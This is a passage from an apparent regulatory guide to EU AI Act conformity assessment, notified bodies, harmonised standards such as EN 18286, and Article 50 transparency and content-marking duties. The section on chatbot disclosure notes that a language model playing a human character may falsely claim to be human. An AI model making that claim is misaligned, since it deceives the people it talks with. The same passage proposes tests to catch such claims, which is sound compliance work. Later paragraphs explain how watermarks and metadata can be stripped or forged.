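Under the same paragraph, high-risk AI does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to involve a third party, but in practice it can have that effect. For example, a toy manufacturer that has always assessed its own products under module A will need a notified body for a toy with a high-risk safety component if the AI standards are still incomplete in August 2028.

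The first part of the paragraph also applies the Annex VII rules on auditing the quality system. Those rules are written for audits by a notified body, but a manufacturer on the standards route has none, so it is unclear how they would apply. The most sensible reading is that the rules apply only where a notified body takes part. Otherwise the option to self-assess, which the legislators took care to confirm, would be of little use.

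#### When Annex III also applies

A system can be a regulated product and also have a use listed in Annex III. Software that sets the order in which doctors see emergency patients may be a medical device, and Annex III also lists emergency triage. Under Annex III alone, the provider would assess the software without an outside body. The Omnibus gave priority to the product law, so the software goes through the usual medical device procedure, which generally involves a notified body.

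Read literally, this priority rule may apply too broadly. It applies wherever a Section A law covers the system, even if that law is not what makes the system high-risk. A wireless camera, for example, is radio equipment, and a Section A law covers radio equipment. That law lets manufacturers assess electrical safety themselves. A company that builds face identification into such a camera could argue that the radio procedure replaces Annex VII, so it needs no notified body for the biometrics. The wording gives this argument some support, but an authority would have good grounds to reject it, because the legislators wanted to prevent duplicate assessments and gave no sign of wanting to exempt biometric systems.

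#### Who may assess these products?

Notified bodies that already work under a Section A law can also assess compliance with the AI requirements if their approval covered certain conditions on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

Recital 18 of the Omnibus describes this power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. On that reading, it would end about six months before the requirements for these products apply in August 2028, so it would help only with early assessments. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for a body to apply but does not specify what it may do while its application is pending. A manufacturer should ask its notified body about this well before 2028.

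#### Removing duplicated duties

The Commission's new power under Article 2(13) to limit duties that a product law already covers could shorten these assessments. If it decided that the risk management rules for medical devices protect patients as well as Article 9 does, a notified body would not need to check both. The Commission cannot abolish the assessment itself, because the power does not extend to Article 43, or to Article 16, which obliges the provider to have the system assessed. Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's decision within three months, or within six if either asks for more time.

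#### Machinery

The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, from Section A to Section B. Article 43 therefore no longer applies to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a machine. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Articles 8 to 15 and the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reporting. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

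Under the Machinery Regulation, a notified body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. This could cover a robot arm that keeps learning how to avoid people. Manufacturers can assess machines on a second list themselves if they apply harmonised standards, and they can always assess machines on neither list themselves.

The Commission's power covers the safety requirements but not these procedures. A notified body that examines a sample of the robot will not automatically have the powers in Annex VII to inspect training data or audit the developer's quality system. The European Parliament and Council wanted protection consistent with the AI Act, but even if the requirements are consistent, compliance with them can be checked less rigorously.

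### Three examples

The first system is the CV tool that ranks applicants. The second is software that a company sells to a private stadium operator, which connects it to ordinary cameras to find banned supporters in the crowd. The third marks suspected tumours on medical scans.

| | CV ranker | Face identification in a stadium | Tumour detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it is high-risk | Annex III, point 4 | Annex III, point 1 | Medical device law (Annex I, Section A) |
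| Assessor | The provider | A notified body, unless the provider fully applies standards | A notified body |
| Procedure | Annex VI | Annex VII | Medical device procedure with AI requirements added |
| Certificate | None | Up to four years | Up to five years |
| EU database under the AI Act | Yes | Yes | No |
| Requirements apply from | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The CV company completes the three checks in Annex VI and can then declare conformity on the same day.

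The seller of the stadium software can assess its own product only if it has fully applied standards covering Articles 8 to 15. If even one requirement lacks a standard, the seller needs a notified body. The assessor would examine, among other things, how often the software mistakes an ordinary supporter for a banned one, and whether the error rate is higher for some groups. The Article 5 ban on live identification concerns law enforcement, so it does not apply here. Data protection law still applies, and the stadium cannot treat a certificate as permission to scan the crowd. If the company later offers the same software to the police, the market surveillance authority becomes the assessor. The Act does not specify whether the earlier certificate counts in that second assessment.

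For the tumour software, the manufacturer first determines the class under the Medical Devices Regulation. Software that provides information for diagnosis is at least class IIa, and is class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, as a missed tumour could. Every class from IIa up requires a notified body, so the manufacturer cannot use the standards route. The notified body reviews the medical evidence and the AI requirements together, and both go into one technical file. If the manufacturer also sells the software for sorting emergency patients, it stays in this procedure because product law takes priority.

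### From assessment to market

When the assessment is complete, the provider draws up the EU declaration of conformity. Annex V requires the declaration to identify the system and the provider, state that the system conforms, and list the standards applied. It must also name any notified body and certificate. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must state that the system complies with data protection law. A product covered by several EU laws needs only one declaration, which the provider keeps for ten years.

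The provider then adds the CE mark, which for software is digital and easy for users to find through the interface or a code. The mark can mislead buyers because other laws also require it. A wireless camera must have one under radio law whether or not anyone has assessed its AI, so a buyer should ask for the declaration, which lists the laws it covers. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the mark also does not protect a company from liability for a defective product.

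The provider of an Annex III system registers it in the EU database before putting it on the market. The entry includes the system's purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, the member states where it is available, the instructions for use, and copies of the declaration and any certificate. A public authority that uses the system must also register its use, but a private employer need not. A rejected applicant could look up the CV tool in the database and read its declaration, but would not find the technical file or any record of the company's own assessment.

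A certificate lasts at most four or five years, and the notified body may set a shorter period. If a certified system stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time. Internal control produces no certificate that could expire, so the CV tool's provider may never have to repeat the formal assessment if the tool never changes substantially. The provider must still keep the file up to date and monitor the tool in use.

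### When does a change require a new assessment?

Under Article 43(4), a system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification (an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose), even if it stays with its current user. If a customer makes the change, the duty to assess passes to the customer.

Changes to a system that keeps learning after release do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical file. Annex IV requires a detailed description, including the technical measures that keep the system compliant, so a sentence allowing the model to "improve over time" would not be enough.

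Suppose the CV tool learns every week from recruiters' decisions. The file could state that only the weights used for ranking may change, that each new version must pass the bias test, and that the company keeps the old version if the new one fails. The test could keep the limits from the first assessment, including a gap of no more than 5 percentage points between men and women. The likely results would then be:

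| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| A weekly update that passes the test | No |
| An update that passes the test but produces a gap of 9 points among real applicants | Yes, unless the company restores a compliant version |
| An unplanned switch to another language model | Yes, if it affects compliance, which the company can find out only by testing |
| A new function that recommends employees for promotion | Yes, because the purpose changes |
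| New colours on the recruiter's screen | No, unless they make the system harder to oversee |

Frequent updates also weaken the test. If an unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the tool produces ten such versions in a year, the company has a 40% chance of releasing at least one. The company should therefore also check results among real applicants and regularly replace the CVs in its test. The tool's rankings influence recruiters' decisions, so it also needs the protection Article 15 requires against feedback loops.

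Under internal control, the provider decides whether a change is substantial. If a notified body is involved, the provider must report to it any change that could affect compliance or the system's purpose, and the body decides whether the change needs a full new assessment or a supplement to the certificate. A biometric provider therefore has an outside check on its plan for future changes, which the CV company lacks. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted in June that the AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification. For now, providers have to decide which changes are substantial without that guidance.

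### Emergency use without a completed assessment

Article 46 allows a market surveillance authority to authorise a high-risk system before its assessment is complete, but only for exceptional reasons of public security or to protect people's lives and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authorisation covers only the authority's member state and lasts for a limited time while the provider finishes the assessment.

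This allows the procedure to be completed later, but the requirements still apply. The authority may authorise the system only if it concludes that the system meets them. During an epidemic, for example, a regional emergency service might want new software to decide which ambulance calls are most urgent. The authority would have to judge the software's accuracy, data and human oversight quickly, without a finished assessment. After authorising a system, the authority must inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object.

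In an urgent case involving public security or an imminent threat to life, police and civil protection authorities may start using the system without authorisation and request it during or after use. If authorisation is refused, they must stop using the system at once and discard the results.

The Article 46 derogation is most useful for biometric systems waiting for a notified body, because a provider that uses internal control sets its own timetable and can often finish sooner. Products in Section A cannot use Article 46 and have only the exceptions in the laws that govern them.

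### When the AI Office is responsible

The Omnibus made the AI Office responsible, under Article 75(1e), for the outside assessment of high-risk systems that it supervises. These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Products covered by Annex I are among the main exceptions to this supervision, and most Annex III systems need no outside assessment. Article 75(1e) will therefore apply mostly to biometric systems, such as an emotion-recognition service that a large AI developer builds on its own model.

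The provider applies to the Commission, which entrusts the assessment to a notified body acting on the Commission's behalf. The provider pays that body directly, and the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if the body performs it badly. The assessment may be technically the same as any other under Annex VII, but the Commission appears to choose the assessor, so the notified body has less incentive to please a large customer in the hope of further work.

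### Do the procedures suit AI?

Jacobs and colleagues argue that the Act borrows procedures from product laws mostly written without AI in mind. A factory inspection can show that each boiler matches an approved sample, but it reveals little about software that changes in use or whose behaviour is hard to predict. For such systems, they consider it essential to assess the organisation behind the system and to continue surveillance once people are using it.

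Their criticism was correct for the original Article 43(3), which let some products pass without an audit of the quality system. They also found a flaw in the Commission's proposed correction, which would have added the audit but deleted the rules on testing and access to data. An assessor could then have approved the organisation without testing the AI. The final text requires the audit and keeps the testing powers. The article was published on 17 July 2026, a week before the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal, and discusses the proposal rather than the final text. The legislators have largely done what the article recommends for Section A products that go to a notified body, but the objection still holds for machinery because the move to Section B took it out of the improved procedure.

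A second criticism is that classification depends on the product law's own rules on third-party assessment, and that law may have put the product in a low-risk group before anyone thought of adding AI. A product that was harmless with a simple switch could become dangerous with a learning controller and still fall outside the high-risk rules. The Omnibus did not solve this. Legislators can update the product laws, as they did for self-learning machinery, but only one law at a time.

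Jacobs and colleagues also considered whether the classification rule covers products that avoid third-party assessment only by following standards. On a strict reading it does not, but they argued that it must, because the conditions in Article 43(3) for using standards would otherwise have no purpose. The new wording supports their argument, since it describes products with high-risk AI that can use the standards route. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) reports that the Commission also interprets the test broadly in its draft, so that it covers more products than businesses may have assumed.

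Their most striking example is custom-made medical devices. Apart from class III implants, these need no third-party assessment even when they carry a high risk, so AI used as their safety component is not high-risk under Article 6(1), and Articles 8 to 15 do not apply to it. The authors call for an urgent correction, which the Omnibus did not make. The gap is limited, however, because the Medical Devices Regulation defines a custom-made device as one made to a written prescription for a single patient, and excludes mass-produced devices. Diagnostic software sold to many hospitals would not qualify, but a model built to guide one patient's treatment might.

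An accreditation body stands to gain from more third-party assessment, and the article's most reassuring finding is that the accreditation standards for assessors suit AI well. However, readers can check most of the article's argument against the laws it maps, and what it says about the product procedures holds up.

Its criticism of internal control is also still valid, because Annex VI provides for a single assessment before release, without the audits and repeat tests in Annex VII. The provider still has to monitor its system and maintain its procedures, but no assessor checks whether it does. For the CV tool, the first outsider to read the file may be an inspector following up a complaint.

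## Do the standards and assessors that the procedure relies on exist yet?

Only one of the standards, EN 18286 on quality management, has legal effect so far. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal in October 2026. The standards for AI systems themselves, such as those on bias, data and cybersecurity, are still drafts. The gap matters most to companies that sell biometric systems. These companies need a notified body to assess their systems until the set of standards is complete.

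### How a standard gains legal effect

The process begins with a request from the Commission. It sent the first request to two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 and replaced it in 2025 to match the final law. The European Commission's FAQ on standards lists ten subjects, including risk management, logging and conformity assessment.

JTC 21, a joint committee of the two organisations, writes the drafts. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend as observers to explain the law and point out problems, but they do not draft or vote.

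When a draft is ready, the national bodies open it to a public enquiry, where anyone can comment. The committee normally revises the text in response, and the national bodies then vote on it. If the vote succeeds, the draft becomes a European standard that companies can buy and follow, but following it does not yet give them a presumption of conformity.

The European Commission must first review the standard and cite it. It told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that it will do the review with its own staff and a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The checklist covers, among other things, whether the tests are reproducible and whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. A trial review of all the drafts in February 2025 found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

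An annex to the standard matches its clauses to the legal requirements that the presumption covers. If an authority doubts that a system meets those requirements, it must show that the system does not. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after its citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

A company can therefore learn little from publication alone. JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. These documents include technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists.

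### Common specifications as a fallback

Under Article 41, the Commission can write common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. It may do so only if no cited standard covers the requirement and none is expected within a reasonable period. The standards organisations must also have refused its request, missed the deadline, departed from the request or failed to address fundamental rights adequately. Common specifications are slightly more binding than standards, because a provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

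The organisations missed both of their deadlines for most of the standards, though sources differ on the date of the second deadline. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from the JTC 21 secretariat, gives August 2026 rather than August 2025.

In February 2026 the European Commission nevertheless had no plans for common specifications. It preferred to support JTC 21 and said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that officials were already drafting such guidance because several standards were not due until April 2027. Providers can learn from guidance what the Commission expects, but following it creates no presumption of conformity and does not let a biometric provider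 assess its own system.

### EN 18286, the first cited standard

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires.

Under the draft that went to public enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the provider identifies the legal requirements that apply, decides which AI systems its procedures cover, and writes a compliance strategy. It also assigns responsibilities to managers and makes sure that staff are competent. Further clauses cover each system's design, testing, data management, documentation, changes, monitoring after release and incident reports. An annex describes how to consult people about effects on their fundamental rights, but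 it is "informative", so a provider can conform to the standard without following it.

The presumption reportedly covers Article 17(1), on the provider's procedures, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), on drawing up the technical file and keeping it up to date. The reported scope does not include what the file must contain and prove.

For the maker of the CV tool, EN 18286 would support a procedure that requires staff to test for bias before each release and to withhold any version that fails. The standard would not set the pass mark, so a company that chose a lenient one could follow its procedure and still sell a tool that disadvantages women. An authority would have to presume that the company's procedures satisfy Article 17, but not that the tool is accurate or fair.

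Some of the publicity blurs this distinction. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything". In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC, which helped write the standard, expects stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. Good procedures may well lead to better products, but nobody can yet measure that effect.

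#### How it differs from ISO/IEC 42001

Many companies first encountered AI management standards through ISO/IEC 42001:2023, an international standard that certification firms already audit against. The Commission decided that it could not be used for Article 17 because it found fundamental differences in what the standard and the Act mean by "risk" and in the purposes of their management systems.

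Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286*, compare the two in slides for the British certification company BSI:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| What an auditor examines | How the organisation governs its AI | How the provider keeps each AI system in line with the Act |
| Design and testing | Requirements for the process, with controls the organisation can select | Requirements for each system |
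| After release | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Monitoring of each system, as the Act requires |
| Serious incidents and contact with authorities | No matching requirements | Dedicated clauses |
| Presumption under the Act | None | Yes, within the scope of the citation |

A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse much of its work on management responsibility, planning, training and document control. Most of what it must add concerns individual systems. BSI sells training and certification, and its slides wrongly state that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party assessment. The slides do, however, agree with the Commission on how the standards differ.

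### The standards still in preparation

Portail Qualité lists the main drafts as of July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), and iTeh Standards' catalogue entries, *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*, give more precise dates for three of them. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft. The second column gives the articles of the Act that each subject mainly relates to.

| Subject | Articles | Draft | Latest recorded status |
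|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry, May 2026 |
| Trustworthiness, part 1: logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Submitted to enquiry on 28 May 2026; publication forecast for 30 May 2027 |
| Trustworthiness, part 2: transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
| Trustworthiness, part 3: human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | In development, July 2026 |
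| Quality and governance of data | 10 | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 |
| Evaluation of computer vision | 15 | prEN 18281 | In development, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Submitted to enquiry on 7 May 2026; publication forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 |

Accuracy and robustness are hard to find in this list. BSI's slides from the same month still assign them to prEN 18229-2, which Luxembourg lists as the draft on transparency. The committee seems to have divided the work differently since the earlier plan, so companies should look up drafts by title rather than number.

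EN 18286 was cited about a year after its enquiry draft of October 2025. If the drafts that reached enquiry in May 2026 take roughly as long, they could have legal effect around May 2027, seven months before the rules for Annex III systems apply. The logging standard may take longer, since the catalogue lists a forecast publication date at the end of May 2027 and the Commission's review comes after publication.

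### Speeding up the work

The JTC 21 secretariat told the Council that the standards were delayed because they are the first of their kind and technically complex, the participants need time to agree, and many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The working groups, which would normally finish the drafts themselves, receive each one for information and final comments before the public enquiry.

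The boards also agreed to skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive. In that case, the committee deals with the comments in the next version of the standard.

This second measure could do more harm than the first, because the enquiry is the main chance for people outside the committee to influence the text. Suppose a disability organisation points out that a test in the bias standard misses applicants who use assistive software, and the whole committee agrees. If there is no formal vote, the first version can still be published with the flawed test. Once the Commission cites that version, providers that use the test gain the presumption of conformity and keep it until a better version is in place. The Commission's review could catch the flaw, but its staff would have to reject or restrict a standard they have waited years for.

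CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary, and say they consulted the organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. They had to weigh the loss of consensus against the risk of having no standards when the rules apply. The first standard, EN 18286, still seems to have had a formal vote, since its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, records that one closed on 11 June 2026.

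### Who should decide questions of value?

A standard on bias may have to specify which differences between groups count as unfair. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the EU's administration, noted in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* that standards bodies have to make broader discretionary choices when fundamental rights are at stake.

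The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory objects that the companies subject to the rules are helping to write them. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) describes the committee, JTC 21, as heavily skewed towards the technology industry. According to the group's figures, reported by Euronews (2025), 55% of the committee's 143 members represented companies (54 members) or consultancies (24), while 9% represented civil society.

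The European Commission replied with a different count. A survey that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness began in March 2025 found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. Both counts could be accurate, because a self-employed consultant might appear as a consultancy in one and as an independent in the other, and the survey could count only those who answered it. Outsiders cannot reconcile the two counts because the survey results are on a members-only platform and the committee's list of members omits their employers.

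Influence is also hard to judge from numbers. An association of small businesses leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ANEC has experts in every working group. But a large company can pay several engineers to attend meetings for years. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, and those grants have to cover their standards work on every subject, not just AI.

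The Commission argues that industry must take part because the work needs technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the result. That justifies including companies, but not letting them decide how much unfairness is acceptable. The Commission's own checklist makes this problem harder to avoid, because the less room a standard leaves for arbitrary choices, the more of those choices the committee has to make itself. If the committee leaves them open, each provider makes them alone. A shared rule that has been through a public enquiry is probably better than hundreds of private ones, provided that outsiders can find out who shaped it.

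#### The Ombudsman's inquiry

At present, outsiders mostly cannot see how the standards are being written. CEN and CENELEC do not release working documents outside the bodies that take part, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else was present or whom they represent. Even ETUC's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which exists to make the work more accessible, refers readers to their national standards body for details because current projects are confidential.

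Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings, much as it must for its own expert groups. The Commission rejected the comparison because its rules for expert groups exclude people with conflicts of interest, which would shut out AI companies. It also argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited, so the Court of Justice's 2024 ruling in favour of public access to harmonised standards does not cover drafts and minutes.

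The first argument answers only part of the complaint, because publishing an expert's employer would not exclude anyone. The second argument is stronger but unsettled, because the Court took no position on documents from the drafting process, as the Ombudsman pointed out in a letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026).

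The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC defended the existing arrangements in a reply that the Commission attached to its answer in February 2026. They cited their confidentiality rules and the public enquiry, and said they had done more than usual to inform the public about AI standards. Their examples were a website, a LinkedIn group and the inclusiveness newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

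The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work, but encouraged it to use the means it has to make their procedures more transparent. Her office publicised the request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). An Ombudsman's suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the standards bodies may finish most of their drafts before it acts.

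### How an assessor becomes a notified body

Articles 28 to 39 set out how a company becomes a notified body, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows what the Omnibus changed.

Each member state has a notifying authority, which examines applicants and supervises them afterwards. An applicant must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not help design, sell or use high-risk AI systems, or offer consultancy that could compromise their judgement. A firm that has advised the maker of a face identification system on its technical file therefore cannot certify that system.

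The applicant also needs enough permanent staff who understand the relevant kinds of AI, the data and the legal requirements. It may subcontract work if the provider agrees, but must have the expertise to judge the subcontractor's work. Staffing may be the hardest condition to meet, because AI developers also want to hire people who can examine a model.

If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. The body may start work if none of them objects within two weeks, or within two months if its application relied on documents instead of an accreditation certificate.

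The notification must specify what the body may assess, using the Annex XIV codes for Section A products and biometric systems. A code for medical devices does not allow a body to certify emotion recognition software.

#### Bodies that already assess products

Many future applicants already assess lifts, toys or medical devices. The European Parliament and Council wanted to spare them a second full examination, so the Omnibus provides for one application and one assessment covering both the product law and the AI Act. Existing product assessors have until 28 January 2028 to apply. This avoids duplicate checks on matters such as independence and insurance, but product assessors must still show that they can test machine-learning models.

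#### Accreditation is not notification

Accreditation confirms that an assessor is competent for a particular kind of work. Notification is a separate decision by a member state that lets the assessor issue certificates under the Act. Accreditation makes that decision easier and shortens the wait for objections, but cannot replace it. DEKRA, a German testing company, has reportedly been accredited, but that alone does not show that it can issue these certificates.

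Providers can check a body's status in NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies, which lists them by law and by scope. The total for the AI Act can overstate how many bodies a particular provider can use. If ten bodies were listed but only one had a biometric code, a biometric provider could use only that one. The provider would also need to ask when that body could begin, since NANDO does not show waiting times.

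### Why biometric providers feel the shortage most

The seller of the stadium software can do without a notified body only if every relevant standard is available in time. If it needed eight standards, each with an independent 90% chance of being on time, the chance of having all eight would be only 43%. But the same committee writes them, so they may well be late together. If CEN and CENELEC publish the logging standard on 30 May 2027, as forecast, and the Commission takes three months to cite it, as it did with EN 18286, the seller will have about three months to apply it before 2 December 2027.

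A careful seller will therefore approach a notified body well before it knows whether it will need one. Other biometric providers have the same reason to do so, except those supplying the police and migration authorities. These early approaches could create a queue in 2027.

Assessors have little reason to hire biometric specialists or otherwise expand for this work, because much of the demand could disappear once the standards are complete. If a notified body leaves the market, its certificates can remain valid for nine months, but only if another body agrees in writing to take responsibility for the systems. A provider may struggle to find a body willing to do this because there are few to choose from.

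The Commission could relieve some of this pressure by writing a common specification for any requirement that still lacks a standard in 2027. Unlike guidance, a common specification would let a biometric provider use internal control, as long as it also applied the standards for all the other requirements in full. Fewer face identification systems would then have an outside assessment before release.

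## What must be shown for chatbots and AI-generated content?

Article 50's transparency duties do not depend on standards bodies or assessors. A company whose system falls only under that article needs no conformity assessment, Annex IV file, registration, CE mark or notified body. It mostly decides for itself what evidence to keep, but it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover if it breaks the rules.

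A system that is also high-risk, such as a chatbot that interviews and ranks job applicants, must still comply with all the high-risk rules. The grace period for older high-risk systems does not cover Article 50.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are the main aid to interpreting Article 50. The Commission (2026) approved their content on 20 July, thirteen days before Article 50 began to apply, and left formal adoption until all the translations were ready.

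| Article 50 | Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) | Provider of a system that interacts directly with people | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | The AI is obvious; lawful crime-fighting, unless the public uses the system to report crimes |
| (2) | Provider of a system that generates or manipulates audio, images, video or text | Mark the output in machine-readable form and make it detectable | Standard editing; no substantial change to the user's input; lawful crime-fighting |
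| (3) | Deployer of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Inform the people exposed to it | Lawful crime-fighting |
| (4) | Deployer that makes deepfakes, or text informing the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content | Lawful crime-fighting; text with human review and editorial responsibility; a lighter duty for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |

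Several duties can apply to one product. A chatbot that generates images falls under the first two, and an advertising agency that uses it to make a fake celebrity endorsement falls under the fourth.

### Telling people they are dealing with AI

A provider can leave out the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are interacting with AI. The European Commission limits this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot on a public website does not.

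The provider must be able to demonstrate that the exception applies. A simple way would be to show the product to 200 people from its likely audience and ask who they think is answering. If 30 of them suspect it is a human, the provider should add the notice.

One prominent notice before the first exchange that the chatbot is AI is usually enough, though AI companions and systems that give health or financial advice will probably need reminders. A line in the terms of service does not count, and neither does calling the chatbot an "assistant". The system must disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks. Providers should test this, because a language model playing a human character may claim to be human. Testers could ask the question in different languages, late in long conversations and during role-play, and record every false answer.

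AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking a table, often contact people who never chose to use them. The Commission expects an agent to identify itself as AI wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person, and to disclose on whose behalf it is acting. A restaurant owner would find it useful to know who the agent is acting for, but a provider could contest that requirement because Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with AI.

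### Notices about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

The third duty falls on the organisation that uses the system. In one of the European Commission's examples, cameras sort visitors to an exhibition room by age, and a sign at each entrance tells them so. The sign does not have to explain why the organisation sorts them, although data protection law may require an explanation. Dated photographs of the signs would be adequate evidence in most cases.

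The duty also covers systems that analyse recordings. A shop that wants to run last month's footage through emotion recognition software may have no way to inform the people in it, and would then not be allowed to analyse the footage.

Biometric categorisation requires a notice whether or not it is high-risk.

### Labelling deepfakes and public-interest text

The Act defines a deepfake as an image, sound recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles an "existing" person, place, event or other thing, and that would falsely appear genuine or true to someone. The European Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented doctor can be a deepfake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. This reading helps prevent deception but stretches the meaning of "existing", and the Court of Justice could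 narrow it.

People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, so a deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark. The European Commission offers icons that deployers may use. A label does not make unlawful content lawful, so the ban on intimate imagery made without consent still applies to labelled content.

AI-written text on matters of public interest needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The review must address the substance and at least check the facts. If an editor approves an article and an AI tool then substantially rewrites a paragraph, the exception no longer applies. Readers cannot see how a text was reviewed or later changed, so a careful publisher would record who reviewed which version, when, and what they checked.

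The labelling duty has a large gap because it does not apply to someone who makes a deepfake in a purely personal capacity, even if they post it on social media. A platform that only spreads the deepfake has no duty under Article 50 either, and the Commission can only encourage it to preserve any marks. For such content, Article 50 requires only one sign of origin, the hidden mark added by the provider's system.

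### How marking works

Marking is the only duty in Article 50 with a technical performance test. Under Article 50(2), the provider's technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The provider must mark the output and give people a way to detect the mark.

The duty covers summaries and rewritten text, but the European Commission exempts translations, spelling corrections and minor changes to a photograph's colours. It also considers that computer code and very short outputs, such as image captions, fall outside the duty.

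Providers can choose from several techniques, each with its own weaknesses. Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the picture or sound. A provider can sign it digitally, so that anyone can check who issued it and whether it has been changed. Forging a signature without the provider's secret key is very hard, but removing the metadata is easy. A screenshot does not copy it, and many websites strip it when a user uploads a picture.

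A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes to pixels that viewers do not notice but software can detect. It can survive a screenshot, but heavy editing or running the picture through another AI model may destroy it. Attackers can sometimes copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph to make it look AI-generated.

Text is harder to watermark because it offers fewer places to hide a pattern. In one method, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. A human writer would use favoured words about 50% of the time. If 130 of the 200 words in a text are favoured, that is strong evidence of a watermark, because fewer than one in 10,000 human texts of that length would reach that number by chance. The same share is much weaker evidence in a 20-word text, because about 13% of human texts that short would have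 at least 13 favoured words. Paraphrasing also weakens the signal, because the new words are chosen without the key.

With fingerprinting, the provider stores a numerical summary of each output and later compares suspect content with its records. The fingerprint cannot be removed from the file because it is not stored there, but a large enough edit can prevent a match, and the provider has to maintain the records. Fingerprinting also cannot cover a model that users run on their own computers, because the provider never receives the output. The Act's recitals list fingerprints among the possible techniques, but a fingerprint on its own fits poorly with a duty to mark the output.

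Open-source systems must also comply with Article 50, although their users may be able to switch the marking off. A company that builds an app on someone else's model may rely on the model supplier's marks but remains responsible for them. It should therefore test the pictures its app produces, in case resizing or compression has damaged the watermark.

### Testing the marks

The European Commission defines each of the four requirements but does not set a threshold for meeting it. The last column shows how a provider could measure each one.

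| Requirement | The Commission's meaning | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The solution detects the provider's marks and lets people tell its AI content apart | Ask ordinary users to check a file and explain the result |
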